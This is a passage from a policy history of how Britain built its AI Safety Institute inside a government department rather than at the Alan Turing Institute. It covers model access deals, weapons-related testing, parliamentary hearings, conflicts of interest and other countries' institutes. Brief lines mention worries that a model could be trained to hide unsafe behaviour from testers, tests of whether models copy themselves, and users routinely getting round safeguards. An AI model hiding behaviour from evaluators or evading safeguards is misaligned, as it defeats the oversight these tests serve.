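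According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, Clifford told MPs in November that the government was not asking for weights "at this stage" because it needed a model only in the form the public would get. Testers would use a chatbot as the public would. If customers could train a model further, testers should be able to do so too, and if a company planned to publish the whole model, testers should have the whole model. This is a sensible rule, but if TIME is right, the government adopted it after failing to get more access. It also doesn't address the risk that someone steals a model and removes its safeguards.

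Because the testers would use a chat window, the models would stay on the companies' computers, where staff could watch the tests. Some researchers worried that a company might then train its model to hide unsafe behaviour from the testers. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or make testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. On 8 November, almost five months after Sunak's speech, Clifford said the access agreements with the three companies were still under negotiation. He blamed commercial and security sensitivities.

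### The Bletchley statement

On 2 November, at the AI summit at Bletchley Park, Amazon Web Services, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI joined the original three companies in supporting tests before and after release. Clifford told MPs that all nine had agreed to provide access for testing extreme risks to national security. He also said the agreement was "not a law" and that the companies could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow".

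The published text is weaker than his description. In *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's chair's statement from the session, companies and governments recognised the importance of working together on testing, but no company promised to hand over a model. Governments accepted a growing role in arranging outside tests of models "developed within their countries". On that wording, testing OpenAI's models was mainly the American government's job, and it would share the results with Britain where it could do so safely. The statement preserved each government's responsibility to protect its own citizens, but it gave Britain no right to test an American model.

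The Taskforce became AISI the same week, and DSIT wrote that it would "seek" for the new institute the access that companies had pledged to the Taskforce. The pledge evidently did not pass automatically to other government bodies. If ministers could ask the companies to extend it to AISI, they could also have asked them to extend it to a charity such as the Turing. There is no known record of anyone asking the companies whether they would agree to that.

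### What AISI got to test

On 5 February 2024 Hogarth announced that AISI had started testing models from leading companies before release. He did not name the models. Google released Gemini Ultra that week, and TIME later learned from three people that AISI had tested it in advance, so it may have been one of them.

The companies were already impatient with AISI's safety tests. China Daily, citing the *Financial Times*, said they wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault. People close to the companies pointed out that the firms had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the tests. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* names Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those asking AISI to hurry.

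MPs had the opposite worry, that AISI was not seeing the models at all. In May the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was "concerned" by suggestions that AISI had been unable to get access to unreleased models, according to Computer Weekly. Its chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models, according to Wired-Gov, which republishes official notices. The committee wrote "if true", so its report does not establish that any particular company refused access.

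AISI also published its first results in May, but they came from tests in April on models that were already public, so they did not resolve the issue the MPs had raised. The Turing could have run similar tests without anyone's permission if it had had the staff.

| Model | When AISI tested it | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | Before release | No significant new risks, according to two people who spoke to TIME |
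| Several publicly available models | April 2024, after release | AISI published headline results on cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomy |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Before release | Anthropic disclosed the test at launch |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Before release | OpenAI disclosed the test at launch |

More detailed results followed late in 2024, about a year and a half after Sunak's speech, when AISI and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests of a version of Claude. It was better than any other model they had tested at software engineering tasks that could speed up AI research. They also found that users could "routinely" get round its safeguards.

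AISI tested 16 models in its first year, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). TIME could confirm that AISI had tested at least three models before release. The companies had therefore partly kept their promise, but AISI disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how many models it had requested but not received.

The arrangement was still voluntary in 2025, when a junior minister described AISI's tests as "voluntary collaboration" with developers in answer to a parliamentary question (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* contrasts this approach with the binding regulation that the European Union and China had chosen. Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a voluntary system made it important to "preserve our relationships with labs". A charity would have depended on the companies' goodwill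 in the same way. Being part of the government gave AISI less power over the companies than ministers had probably hoped.

### ARC Evals as a counterexample

Eight weeks before the summit, Sunak's own Taskforce reported that the non-profit ARC Evals, now called METR, had tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. At least two of the three companies had therefore been willing to open unreleased models to an outside, non-governmental body. Yet Sunak said at the summit that until then only the companies had been testing the safety of new models, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Clifford was more accurate when he told MPs that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 mostly by itself but with "a few external contractors".

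The access that companies gave ARC Evals doesn't prove that they would have opened their models to the Turing. ARC Evals grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose co-founder Paul Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team. The companies had good reason to think that his colleagues understood the models and would be discreet. The Turing had no comparable group. Many of its researchers also worked for universities, and its industrial partners included Samsung, which had its own interest in AI, so a developer might have worried about who else would see an unreleased model.

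But ministers could have addressed these staffing and confidentiality problems by funding a separate team at the Turing, barring its members from working with other companies and limiting who could enter its offices. They faced similar problems at the Taskforce, whose chair owned shares in AI companies and whose research director still worked at Oxford.

ARC Evals also had a narrow task, testing whether models could copy themselves, and the Taskforce named only two companies that ARC Evals had worked with. Sunak got promises from three companies at one meeting and broader support from nine at the summit. No charity could have called their leaders to Downing Street or brought them together with heads of government. But Sunak could have used that influence to ask the companies to let the Turing do the testing on the government's behalf.

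Ministers could also threaten to legislate, which neither ARC Evals nor the Turing could do. Sunak's government preferred light regulation, but before the 2024 election Labour promised binding rules for companies building the most powerful models. A company might co-operate with voluntary tests in the hope of avoiding such rules, and it would have had that incentive wherever ministers had put the testers.

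Agreements with other countries are a better argument for a government unit. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI). Since most of the leading developers were American, this gave Britain a second way to get access to their models. The Turing could have done some of the tests under such an agreement, but the American government would probably have wanted to sign it with another government. The agreement may also have helped AISI keep its access. In 2026 AISI was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess its Claude Mythos model, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

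In its November 2023 paper, DSIT also suggested that AISI could act as a "trusted intermediary" between AI companies, because competition law and worries about trade secrets made it hard for them to share information with each other. Being part of a government department helped AISI in this role, since a department has no product to sell. The Turing didn't sell AI models either, but it did take money from companies, and a developer might reasonably have wanted to know which ones before sharing information with it.

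### Testing for biological weapons

DSIT also argued that only governments could run evaluations related to national security, because these needed "very sensitive knowledge". Clifford told MPs that private companies did not know enough about the most extreme biological and cyber threats to test for them properly.

DSIT's plans were not fully consistent with its claim. It wrote in the same paper that tests for misuse, including help with weapons, would draw on expertise "inside and outside of government". The Taskforce's partners already included Gryphon Scientific and RAND, so its officials evidently thought outsiders could do at least part of the work.

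To find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, testers have to choose tasks, give them to the model, mark its answers and decide how much those answers would matter in the real world. Classified knowledge is much more useful for some of these steps than for others.

To choose good test tasks, testers need to know what stops attackers from succeeding, and intelligence agencies may know about unpublicised failed attempts. Without their help, testers could spend months testing for a skill that attackers already have and overlook one they lack.

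AISI's testers did not need to include secrets in the tasks they gave the model, and the deal with the companies did not allow it. They used harmless substitutes. Irving explained that they could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gave detailed, expert advice on one could do the same for the other. A biologist without security clearance could write many of these questions and mark the answers. The method works only if the two viruses are similar enough, which someone with specialist knowledge would have to check.

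Classified knowledge also matters when testers interpret the result. The AI Safety Institute wanted to estimate a model's "counterfactual impact", meaning how much more an attacker could do with the model than without it. The danger hardly changes if the model helps with something attackers already find easy, but the government may need to act quickly if it helps with a step that has defeated them. An outside scientist can measure how good the model's advice is but may not know which steps have defeated attackers.

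The AI Security Institute says it runs three kinds of test: automated sets of hundreds of questions, in-depth probing of a model by experts on particular threats, and trials comparing novices working with and without AI. Outsiders could run most of the question sets and many of the trials. The threat experts are the most likely to need classified knowledge, but not all of them would have to work for the organisation running the tests.

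AISI also withholds some results because they contain sensitive material. A precise account of how a model can help someone make a weapon might be useful to a weapon-maker. Charities and companies can keep secrets too, but only the government can decide to release government secrets. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, it published a paper on AI risks that included previously classified information, according to Hogarth.

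DSIT was therefore right that some national security evaluations need government involvement, but this justifies a smaller government unit than the one it built. A few officials with security clearance could have helped choose the tasks and interpret the results, while the Turing or another outside body employed most of the scientists. This would have been slower, since officials would have had to decide each time what they could tell the scientists. In AISI, researchers and national security officials worked in the same teams, which was an advantage, and probably a large one when a company allowed little time for testing before a release.

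### The Turing's security work in 2023

An official deciding where to place security-related AI research would have known about the Turing because of CETaS and its partnerships with GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and MI5.

But a partnership with an intelligence agency doesn't mean access to its secrets. GCHQ could, for example, pay for research on detecting cyber-attacks and let the researchers publish everything they found. There is no known public record of how many Turing staff had security clearance in 2023, at what level, or whether the institute had rooms and computers approved for secret work. Its offices in the British Library may not have been ideal for this, but staff could have used a partner's premises.

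A lack of clearances would not have ruled the Turing out, because the government could have vetted a new team there and approved its site for secret material. It routinely vets people who work for defence companies and other outside organisations, and approves some of their sites. Vetting can take months and usually requires several years' residence in Britain, which would have been a problem for some of the Turing's foreign recruits, but DSIT had the same difficulty with its own.

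DSIT, which was only a few months old, did not have the classified knowledge either. Much of the government's expertise on biological weapons was at Porton Down, a defence laboratory, and much of its expertise on cyber-attacks was at GCHQ. The Taskforce had to borrow knowledge in both fields, as the Turing would have. The Turing already worked with GCHQ and with the Ministry of Defence, which ran Porton Down.

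DSIT could probably get access to classified knowledge more easily than the Turing. Departments lend each other officials and have established ways of sharing secret papers, and GCHQ's director sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. The Turing would have needed new agreements about what its staff could see and who was responsible if something leaked. Its trustees might also have had to oversee work they were not allowed to know much about. These are good reasons to prefer a department, but no minister or official is known to have cited them for rejecting the Turing.

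DSIT's November paper mentions the Turing only in connection with AI's effects on society, and not in the passages on weapons, cyber-attacks or the national security community, where the institute's defence programme would have belonged. This is a small clue to how officials saw the institute. They may have judged that the defence programme lacked the right skills or clearances. They may also have thought of the Turing mainly as a place for research on AI ethics, and much of its published work would have looked like that to them.

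## September 2023 to February 2024: the unit becomes permanent and its critics respond

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, the government made the Taskforce permanent, kept it in DSIT and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. Ministers had more choice than in the summer. The unit had shown that it could recruit, and with the summit deadline past, ministers could have moved its researchers to the Turing or to a new body. If they distrusted the Turing, or expected others to distrust its results, they now had a chance to say so.

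They did not criticise it in public. The best evidence of what they thought comes from a House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models. The committee questioned the heads of both organisations in September and the minister for AI in November.

### The hearing of 12 September

Hogarth gave evidence alongside Jean Innes, the Turing's incoming chief executive. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the other witnesses were Neil Lawrence of Cambridge and Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that builds open models.

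Hogarth told the peers that the Taskforce's "core objective" was "state capacity", meaning that the state should have its own people who understood AI well enough to test it. He took up Innes's comparison with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Parliament had 12 years to work out rules, between the first successful use of IVF in 1978 and the law of 1990, and had the help of an inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Hogarth said Britain had managed this well because the public sector, including universities, already had the expertise.

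He said that some of the most brilliant academics in AI had moved to private companies, which were now "marking their own homework". He thought that OpenAI had made an earnest attempt to assess GPT-4 before releasing it, but that the public could not keep relying on such attempts as the technology became more powerful.

IVF is an odd precedent for a government unit, because much of the expertise Hogarth was praising belonged to universities. His argument works only if universities could no longer supply it. He said he had hired ten researchers with frontier experience and had spent most of the money so far on bringing such people "into government". None of the peers asked why the researchers could not work somewhere else.

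A better argument for employing them in a department is that officials who get all their technical advice from outside still need a colleague who can judge it. Hogarth came close to this when he said the civil service had brilliant people but lacked technical expertise to complement them. Innes, who had worked in a department, agreed that it was hard to find people there who understood these issues.

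Hogarth did not mention the Turing, and Innes did not ask for a part in the Taskforce's work. She said that most cutting-edge research took place in industrial laboratories, so "we cannot do what we have always done", and she called AI "a challenge for government". When Lord Lipsey said he had noticed growing criticism of the Turing's sense of direction, she replied, "I do not accept the criticisms", and cited the institute's new strategy and its work with MI5 and the air traffic control company NATS. She said the institute stood "ready to play our part".

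None of those examples involved testing LLMs. Earlier in the hearing, Innes had described guidance on explaining decisions made with AI, which the Turing wrote with the Information Commissioner, and research on online abuse, which found that half the abusive tweets targeted 12 Premier League footballers. This work was useful, but it was very different from testing whether a model could help with a cyber-attack. Innes was new to the job and her institute depended on state money, so she had good reasons not to challenge the Taskforce. But her predecessor, Adrian Smith, had not publicly bid for the testing work either.

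Lawrence asked why, if security was the priority, the government was not doing this work in the Ministry of Defence. He pointed out that the US deputy secretary of defense led a comparable task force. He also warned that a central group of specialists can learn quickly but often struggles to spread its knowledge through an organisation. A team at the Turing, outside the government, would have struggled even more with this. The chair moved on to the budget, and Hogarth did not answer the question about defence.

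### The advisory board

The Taskforce had announced an advisory board five days before the hearing. Its progress report described the board as "spanning AI Research and National Security". The members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler, and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser. Hogarth thought these four had never sat on a board together.

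Having Bengio and Christiano as advisers would make researchers worried about catastrophic risks take the unit seriously, and Keast-Butler's presence would reassure officials who handled secrets. In his first months, Hogarth probably needed the trust of these two groups more than anyone else's. None of the five members he named at the hearing came from the Turing.

Baroness Harding told Hogarth that the board also had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and reminded him that Warnock had been a philosopher, not a biologist. Hogarth asked for patience because he had been in the job for only 11 weeks. He mentioned the fifth member, Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP who could speak for doctors whose patients had already used ChatGPT to diagnose themselves.

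He also called the order of work "a sequencing challenge". Security came first because the harm could be so great. He gave the example of WannaCry, a ransomware attack that caused £90 million of damage and disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts. Harding still thought he was building "a single-discipline task force".

Hogarth's order of work made sense for a team of ten with a summit seven weeks away, but it does not explain the board's membership, since inviting a philosopher would have taken almost no effort. Stokes-Lampard, a GP, brought experience from outside AI and security but was not an ethicist.

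The field was also so small that advisers had ties to the Taskforce's partners. According to techUK's summary of the Frontier AI Taskforce announcement, Christiano headed the organisation from which ARC Evals grew.

In November, the Bishop of Leeds asked Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, whether ethicists were working with the new institute. Camrose did not know. According to the transcript published by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, his official Sam Cannicott replied that AISI would need ethicists for its work on manipulation and trust. Cannicott named Rumman Chowdhury as someone already involved, but she had left by February.

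The bishop called this "a utilitarian understanding of ethics". He did not elaborate, but he may have meant that Cannicott was treating ethics as a matter of measuring harm. Testers can measure how often a model manipulates people, but somebody still has to decide how much manipulation is acceptable.

### Making the Taskforce permanent

DSIT gave AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. AISI's three functions were testing advanced systems, researching safety, and sharing information among governments, companies, academics and the public. Hogarth and his advisory board stayed, and DSIT planned to appoint a chief executive. The institute also staffed an international report on AI safety that Bengio was to lead. DSIT's policy officials kept the Taskforce's work on public services and British AI capability.

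DSIT wrote that AISI was "not a regulator" and would not certify any system as safe. When the bishop asked what would happen if a company ignored the government's safety advice, Camrose said that the company might be breaking an existing rule, which a regulator could enforce. If it was not, its refusal would be evidence that the government needed a new law. Until then, AISI could only persuade companies to act, so it mattered a great deal whether people believed its results.

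DSIT promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, as long as AISI could show that it still needed the money. Camrose put this at about £65 million a year and £400 million in total. The annual figure was more than the Turing's entire income in 2022–23 and over four times its core grant. EPSRC had recently been awarding that grant one year at a time, whereas ministers were planning to 2030 for a unit that had employed researchers for only a few months. The commitment showed that ministers had confidence in AISI, but it does not mean they had lost confidence in the Turing.

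*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter to the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, came closest to explaining why the work belonged in government. Donelan wrote that companies tested their models to no common standard, so governments had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations", and that governments also had to understand AI to make good policy on it. She repeated the claim that only governments could run national security tests and added that such tests "could have legal ramifications for private actors", a reason DSIT had left out of its published paper.

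She did not explain the legal problem. She may have meant that a private tester might break the law by collecting instructions for making a weapon in order to mark a model's answers. The Turing would presumably have counted as private. But the government already lets defence companies do work that would otherwise be illegal, so it could probably have made a similar arrangement with a charity like the Turing.

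Donelan's point about public accountability is a stronger argument for housing AISI in a government department. If AISI made a serious mistake, Parliament could demand an explanation from the technology secretary, and voters could eventually remove the government. The Turing's trustees answered to the charity regulator and their funders. But Donelan was comparing governments with AI companies, and did not mention charities or universities.

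### The part left to the Turing

In its paper on AISI, DSIT gave the Turing no money, staff, seat on the advisory board or formal agreement. It only listed the Turing as one of the bodies whose work on AI's effects on society AISI would build on, along with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two research programmes. A government press statement, reported by Markson, added only that AISI would "look to work closely" with the Turing.

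The Turing's one other role in the government's plans was leading the AI Standards Hub with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. In his evidence, Camrose listed the hub among the bodies supporting Britain's approach to AI and said it developed expertise in standards for evaluating existing models, but he did not mention the Turing itself.

These roles suited what the Turing's own staff emphasised. Florian Ostmann, its head of AI governance, had told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in October that the institute saw ethical AI as a very broad category, covering how people designed and used a system, including for fraud, and the system's wider effects on employment and democracy. DSIT's officials could have given the Turing these narrower roles and still trusted its work.

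### The displaced academics

Lawrence, who had been advising the government for seven years, told the September hearing that he felt "a little annoyed" when Hogarth talked about the lack of expertise in government. The AI Council had worked with UKRI to prepare research programmes, including two hubs of about £30 million each, one for trustworthy autonomous systems and the other for responsible AI. Lawrence was "utterly confused" that these investments had received so little attention. He blamed the upheaval of setting up a new department rather than hostility to academics.

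He was also nervous about the attention paid to "quite a small investment". The Taskforce's £50 million a year was about 0.7 per cent of UKRI's annual spending of about £7 billion.

Hogarth and Lawrence could both have been right, because Hogarth was describing the shortage of full-time specialists inside DSIT and Lawrence was thinking of the advisers and research programmes outside it. An adviser who attends a few meetings a year cannot spend a month testing a model. The research programmes employed people who might have done that work, but the government would have had to pay the programmes to change their plans.

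DSIT in effect replied by promising partnerships with academics. Responsible AI UK, apparently the second of Lawrence's hubs, was on the same list as the Turing.

After the AI Council closed, some people suggested that ministers had created the Taskforce because the council had failed to warn them about LLMs. Wendy Hall objected. In November 2023, Stowell reminded Camrose that Hall had told the committee the council wrote to the responsible minister in 2022. The council's memo and letter on LLMs from December 2022 support Hall's account.

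Camrose told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that it would not be fair to say the council had failed. His official Lizzie Greenhalgh said the council's insights had helped drive the creation of the Taskforce. Camrose's defence of the council proves little, because ministers rarely criticise departing volunteers in public. But Greenhalgh did not have to credit the council, and her answer is evidence against the idea that ministers created the Taskforce because they distrusted their academic advisers.

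Camrose said the council members' terms had ended and that its quarterly meetings had slowed officials down, because they were always preparing for the next meeting or responding to the last. Another minister, Paul Scully, said in a written answer that a wider group of advisers would "expand the diversity of input" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, 2023).

Both reasons are plausible. Ministers would get advice faster, but they would probably get less unsolicited advice. A council can choose its own subjects and write to a minister uninvited, as this one had done about LLMs, whereas experts whom officials consult individually as needed mostly answer the questions they are asked.

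### Was the idea of safety too narrow?

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its conclusions in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) in February 2024. The committee supported the government's general approach but thought it had "recently pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" (quoted in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK regulation of AI and large language models*, 2024).

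The Lords committee wanted ministers to do more to help Britain benefit from AI and deal with near-term risks to security and society. It feared that the country would otherwise come to depend on foreign technology companies, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Brooks had made a related criticism in September. He welcomed the Taskforce but said that most businesses would need small models they could adapt themselves, and that France was putting €40 million into open-source AI.

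Before the committee reported, Camrose had accepted that the government's emphasis had moved towards safety, but he called the choice between safety and innovation a "false dichotomy", arguing that people would not adopt AI they did not trust. In a May 2024 letter published by UK Parliament, Donelan replied to the committee that her approach was balanced.

The budget supports her point about economic opportunity. Camrose said the government had just added £500 million to the £900 million it had already committed to computing power, far more than AISI would receive.

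The government's record on everyday harms is harder to defend. DSIT had a separate team, the Central AI Risk Function, to look at all the risks of AI and advise regulators. Harding contrasted AISI's £400 million with the team's funding and asked what the team's budget was. Greenhalgh did not know, but promised to send the committee details.

### Regulatory capture

The committee also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve its interests instead of the public's. Lawrence had raised the same danger in September, saying that large technology companies wanted to keep AI systems closed to prevent competitors from disrupting their business.

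AISI had no rules for companies to weaken, but they could still influence it. It needed their permission to test unreleased models and hired some of their former staff, and DSIT was discussing secondments from them. AISI's findings would also help the government decide what to regulate. If AISI worked mostly with companies that kept their models closed, and came to share their view of the dangers of open models, the government might restrict open models and so protect those companies from competition. The dangers were real, and Hogarth told the peers that criminals had adapted open image models to produce child sexual abuse material. An outsider would therefore find it hard to tell whether advice to restrict open models was sound or a result of the companies' influence.

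When Stowell asked how the department would avoid capture, Camrose talked mostly about competition. He said that the government would not have done a good job if the companies that succeeded in AI were "simply the same companies that succeeded previously", and that it wanted to help smaller firms. This did not address capture, since a department can support start-ups and still rely too much on OpenAI or Google for its understanding of risk.

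The government was more specific in its formal response in May 2024, which said that AISI's research staff had to declare conflicts of interest, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs*. Such declarations can reveal that a researcher owns shares in a company, but not that a whole team has gradually adopted a company's way of thinking. Stowell regretted that ministers had made no public commitment to "strengthening governance measures to guard against regulatory capture", the trade site CoinGeek reported.

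### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth told the peers there was "some definite lunacy" in selling valuable investments to take an unpaid job. Stowell thanked him for his public service but asked for as much disclosure as possible. Sarah Munby would not publish the agreement with Hogarth but offered to discuss it with Stowell in person.

The Citizens, a campaign group, had already gone further, claiming in Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) that private interests risked having undue influence over the Taskforce. It based this claim on the backgrounds of people involved in the unit, which can reveal connections to companies but are not evidence that those companies changed a decision.

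DSIT's later disclosure, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, answered many of the questions about his money. DSIT had found four investments that fell directly within the Taskforce's work. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic and in the AI safety firms Conjecture and Lakera. The price was based on their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so that he would not profit from anything that happened afterwards. He arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth investment, his shares in Stability AI. Brooks, who worked for Stability AI, sat beside Hogarth at the September hearing and praised his appointment, but neither man mentioned the investment.

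Hogarth also sold his shares in Faculty, a company that DSIT had not considered within the Taskforce's scope but that was one of its partners by October 2023. DSIT gave no dates for his sales, so it is unclear whether he still owned the shares when the Taskforce chose Faculty. He had agreed to stay out of procurement decisions on companies in which he had a financial interest, which should have covered Faculty.

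He remained a partner in Plural, an investment firm. To limit the conflict, he agreed not to take part in the firm's decisions about companies within AISI's scope or to pass on confidential information. These were serious precautions, and the rule on prices was unusually strict, but in 2023 peers had to take most of them on trust. According to Computer Weekly, the committee accepted in its report that "some conflicts of interest are inevitable" and praised business leaders who lost money by entering public service.

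### Ministers, universities and independence

No form of organisation could have satisfied everyone who needed to believe the results.

| Whose trust | A unit in DSIT | The Turing |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Has no AI products to sell, but serves ministers who might regulate them | Has no AI products to sell, but takes money from other companies |
| Security agencies | Can share secrets within government; GCHQ's director on the advisory board | Existing partnerships with GCHQ and MI5, with unclear access to secrets |
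| Academics | Some joined; others felt that ministers had ignored their work | Close to many of them, though its partner universities did not all benefit equally |
| Parliament | Can question the ministers and officials in charge | Can question its chief executive, but no minister runs it |
| The public | Elected ministers are responsible, but could hold back bad news | Further from political pressure, but nobody elects its trustees |

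The Turing's conflicts of interest mostly concerned who received its money. The universities that appointed five of its trustees also won grants from it. If ministers had given the institute £65 million a year for testing, those trustees would have had a reason to send the work to their own departments instead of hiring a permanent team. That might have made the tests slower or worse.

But a university that took no money from the company under test would have had little reason to hide a dangerous result, because universities do not lose money when OpenAI delays a model. Academics did have ties to the industry, and Lawrence himself held the DeepMind professorship at Cambridge.

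Ministers had a more direct interest in the results. They wanted AI companies to invest in Britain and needed their co-operation to test models, so a damaging report about a leading company could be very inconvenient. The technology secretary was responsible both for strengthening the AI industry and for the body that tested its products. A minister could protect a company without interfering in a test, for example by delaying publication or moving staff to another subject. There is no known case of this from AISI's first months, but outsiders would have found it hard to detect.

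The Turing's trustees could have refused such a request, but this would have been risky because the state provided most of the institute's income. AISI would have found it harder to resist a minister's instruction, because it had no board of trustees or law of its own to protect it. Donelan's argument about public accountability has a weakness here, because Parliament can hold a minister responsible for AISI's actions only if it finds out about them, and the minister controls much of that information.

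In October, Katherine Holden of the trade body techUK told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that her members wanted the central team that would support regulators to be "meaningfully independent of the political cycle" and to report almost directly to Parliament. She was not talking about AISI, but it posed a similar problem. A testing institute set up on those terms would have been publicly accountable without taking orders from a minister, and universities would not have appointed its board. It would probably have needed an act of Parliament, and ministers are not known to have considered one when they made the Taskforce permanent.

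## 2023 to 2026: where other countries placed their AI safety institutes

Between November 2023 and January 2025, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and France each announced or opened an AI safety institute. All five relied on existing research bodies, and none followed Britain in hiring a new scientific team directly into a ministry. Their decisions came too late to influence British ministers in the spring of 2023, but they are the closest there is to a test of building on an existing body, the option Britain passed over.

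| Country | Host | Start | Published budget and staff | Tests of frontier models before release | Name and status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department | Announced November 2023 | $10 million a year; no known staff figure | Yes | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence; acting director only |
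| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | 22 May 2024 | S$50 million for the whole centre from October 2022; no known staff figure | None known | Singapore AI Safety Institute; no known change |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research institute | 27 November 2024 | 10 ETRI staff, with about 20 more planned; no known budget | None known | AI Safety Institute; no known change |
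| Canada | An office in the federal innovation department, with research through outside bodies | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years; no known staff figure | None known | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute; still running |
| France | A network of four existing bodies, led from the prime minister's office | 31 January 2025 | No known figures | None known | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA); no known change |

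Institutes can test models in confidence, as AISI did with Google's Gemini Ultra, so "none known" does not mean none.

### A university centre in Singapore

Singapore gave the job to an existing university research centre, roughly as Britain would have done by choosing the Turing. In June 2022 the government appointed Nanyang Technological University to set up a Digital Trust Centre, according to EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. The centre was to work on privacy, digital identity and ways for organisations to share data safely. Nearly two years later the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency behind the centre, also made it the country's AI safety institute, according to the university's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

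Given its background, Singapore's Digital Trust Centre had no better claim to test frontier models than the Turing had in 2023, and arguably a weaker one, since the Turing was already funding research on how to benchmark LLMs. A government can designate an institute in a day, so the new title does not show that the centre gained the staff to do this work. The grant described in Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* predates the designation and covers all the centre's work, so it is impossible to tell how much Singapore spends on AI safety.

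The centre runs the institute in partnership with IMDA, according to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, so a university team has a formal link to the state. It was also discussing joint research with the British and American institutes, according to IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*. Those government institutes were therefore at least willing to talk to one based in a university, although it is much easier to get talks than a role in testing an unreleased model.

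### South Korea's institute at ETRI

On the day Singapore designated its centre, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said at the AI summit in Seoul that his government would open an AI safety institute at ETRI. He explained that people's anxiety about AI's risks could not be ignored, according to Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*.

Korean officials visited Britain, the United States and Japan to study their institutes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. They may already have chosen ETRI to host Korea's own institute, but the visits did not persuade them to move it into a ministry.

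The AI safety institute at ETRI had its own director, its own offices in Pangyo, well away from ETRI's headquarters in Daejeon, and three divisions for policy, evaluation and technology. It was to open with ten ETRI staff and some people on loan from other institutions, and to hire about 20 more from 2025. British ministers could have asked the Turing to set up a similar institute.

The institute opened on 27 November 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024), just over six months after the minister's announcement. If British ministers had announced a team at the Turing on 24 April 2023, the same timetable would have had it open at the end of October, just before the Bletchley summit. If they had waited until 18 June, when safety research became a key focus of the Taskforce, it would have opened just before Christmas. The Taskforce itself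 had about 14 researchers some four months after Hogarth's appointment. Using an existing research body would probably not have saved Britain any time, but it need not have taken years, as Sentinel might have.

ETRI also had to compete with companies for staff. In June 2024 its president, Bang Seung-chan, hinted that he might recruit Ha Jung-woo, who ran an AI centre at Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*, the government had made such hires easier by loosening the rules for public research institutes. A research host can therefore still be bound by the state's rules on staff, as DSIT was when it needed special allowances to pay its researchers.

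The job went instead to Kim Myuhng-joo, a computer security specialist who had long campaigned for digital ethics, according to Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership*. At the opening he told reporters that the institute would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", and that it would clear obstacles for Korean AI companies selling abroad, The Asia Business Daily reported. The main task of Britain's AISI was to find out whether other countries' models were dangerous. An institute that mainly helps domestic companies meet foreign standards has less need for early access to OpenAI's next model, so the Korean institute's lack of any known pre-release tests is only weak evidence that ETRI was a poor host.

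### Canada and France divide the work

Canada kept policy in a government department and paid for research outside it. An office in the innovation department handles policy and relations with other countries, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which already ran the national AI strategy, manages projects that researchers propose. The National Research Council, a government research body, carries out projects that the government requests.

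CIFAR, which is outside the government, receives C$27 million of the C$50 million announced for the institute in the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The money funds work on evaluating advanced models, detecting AI-generated content and protecting privacy, among other subjects. Representatives of Canada's three national AI institutes sit on the council that guides the research, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). One of the three is Mila, which Blair and Hague had contrasted with the Turing.

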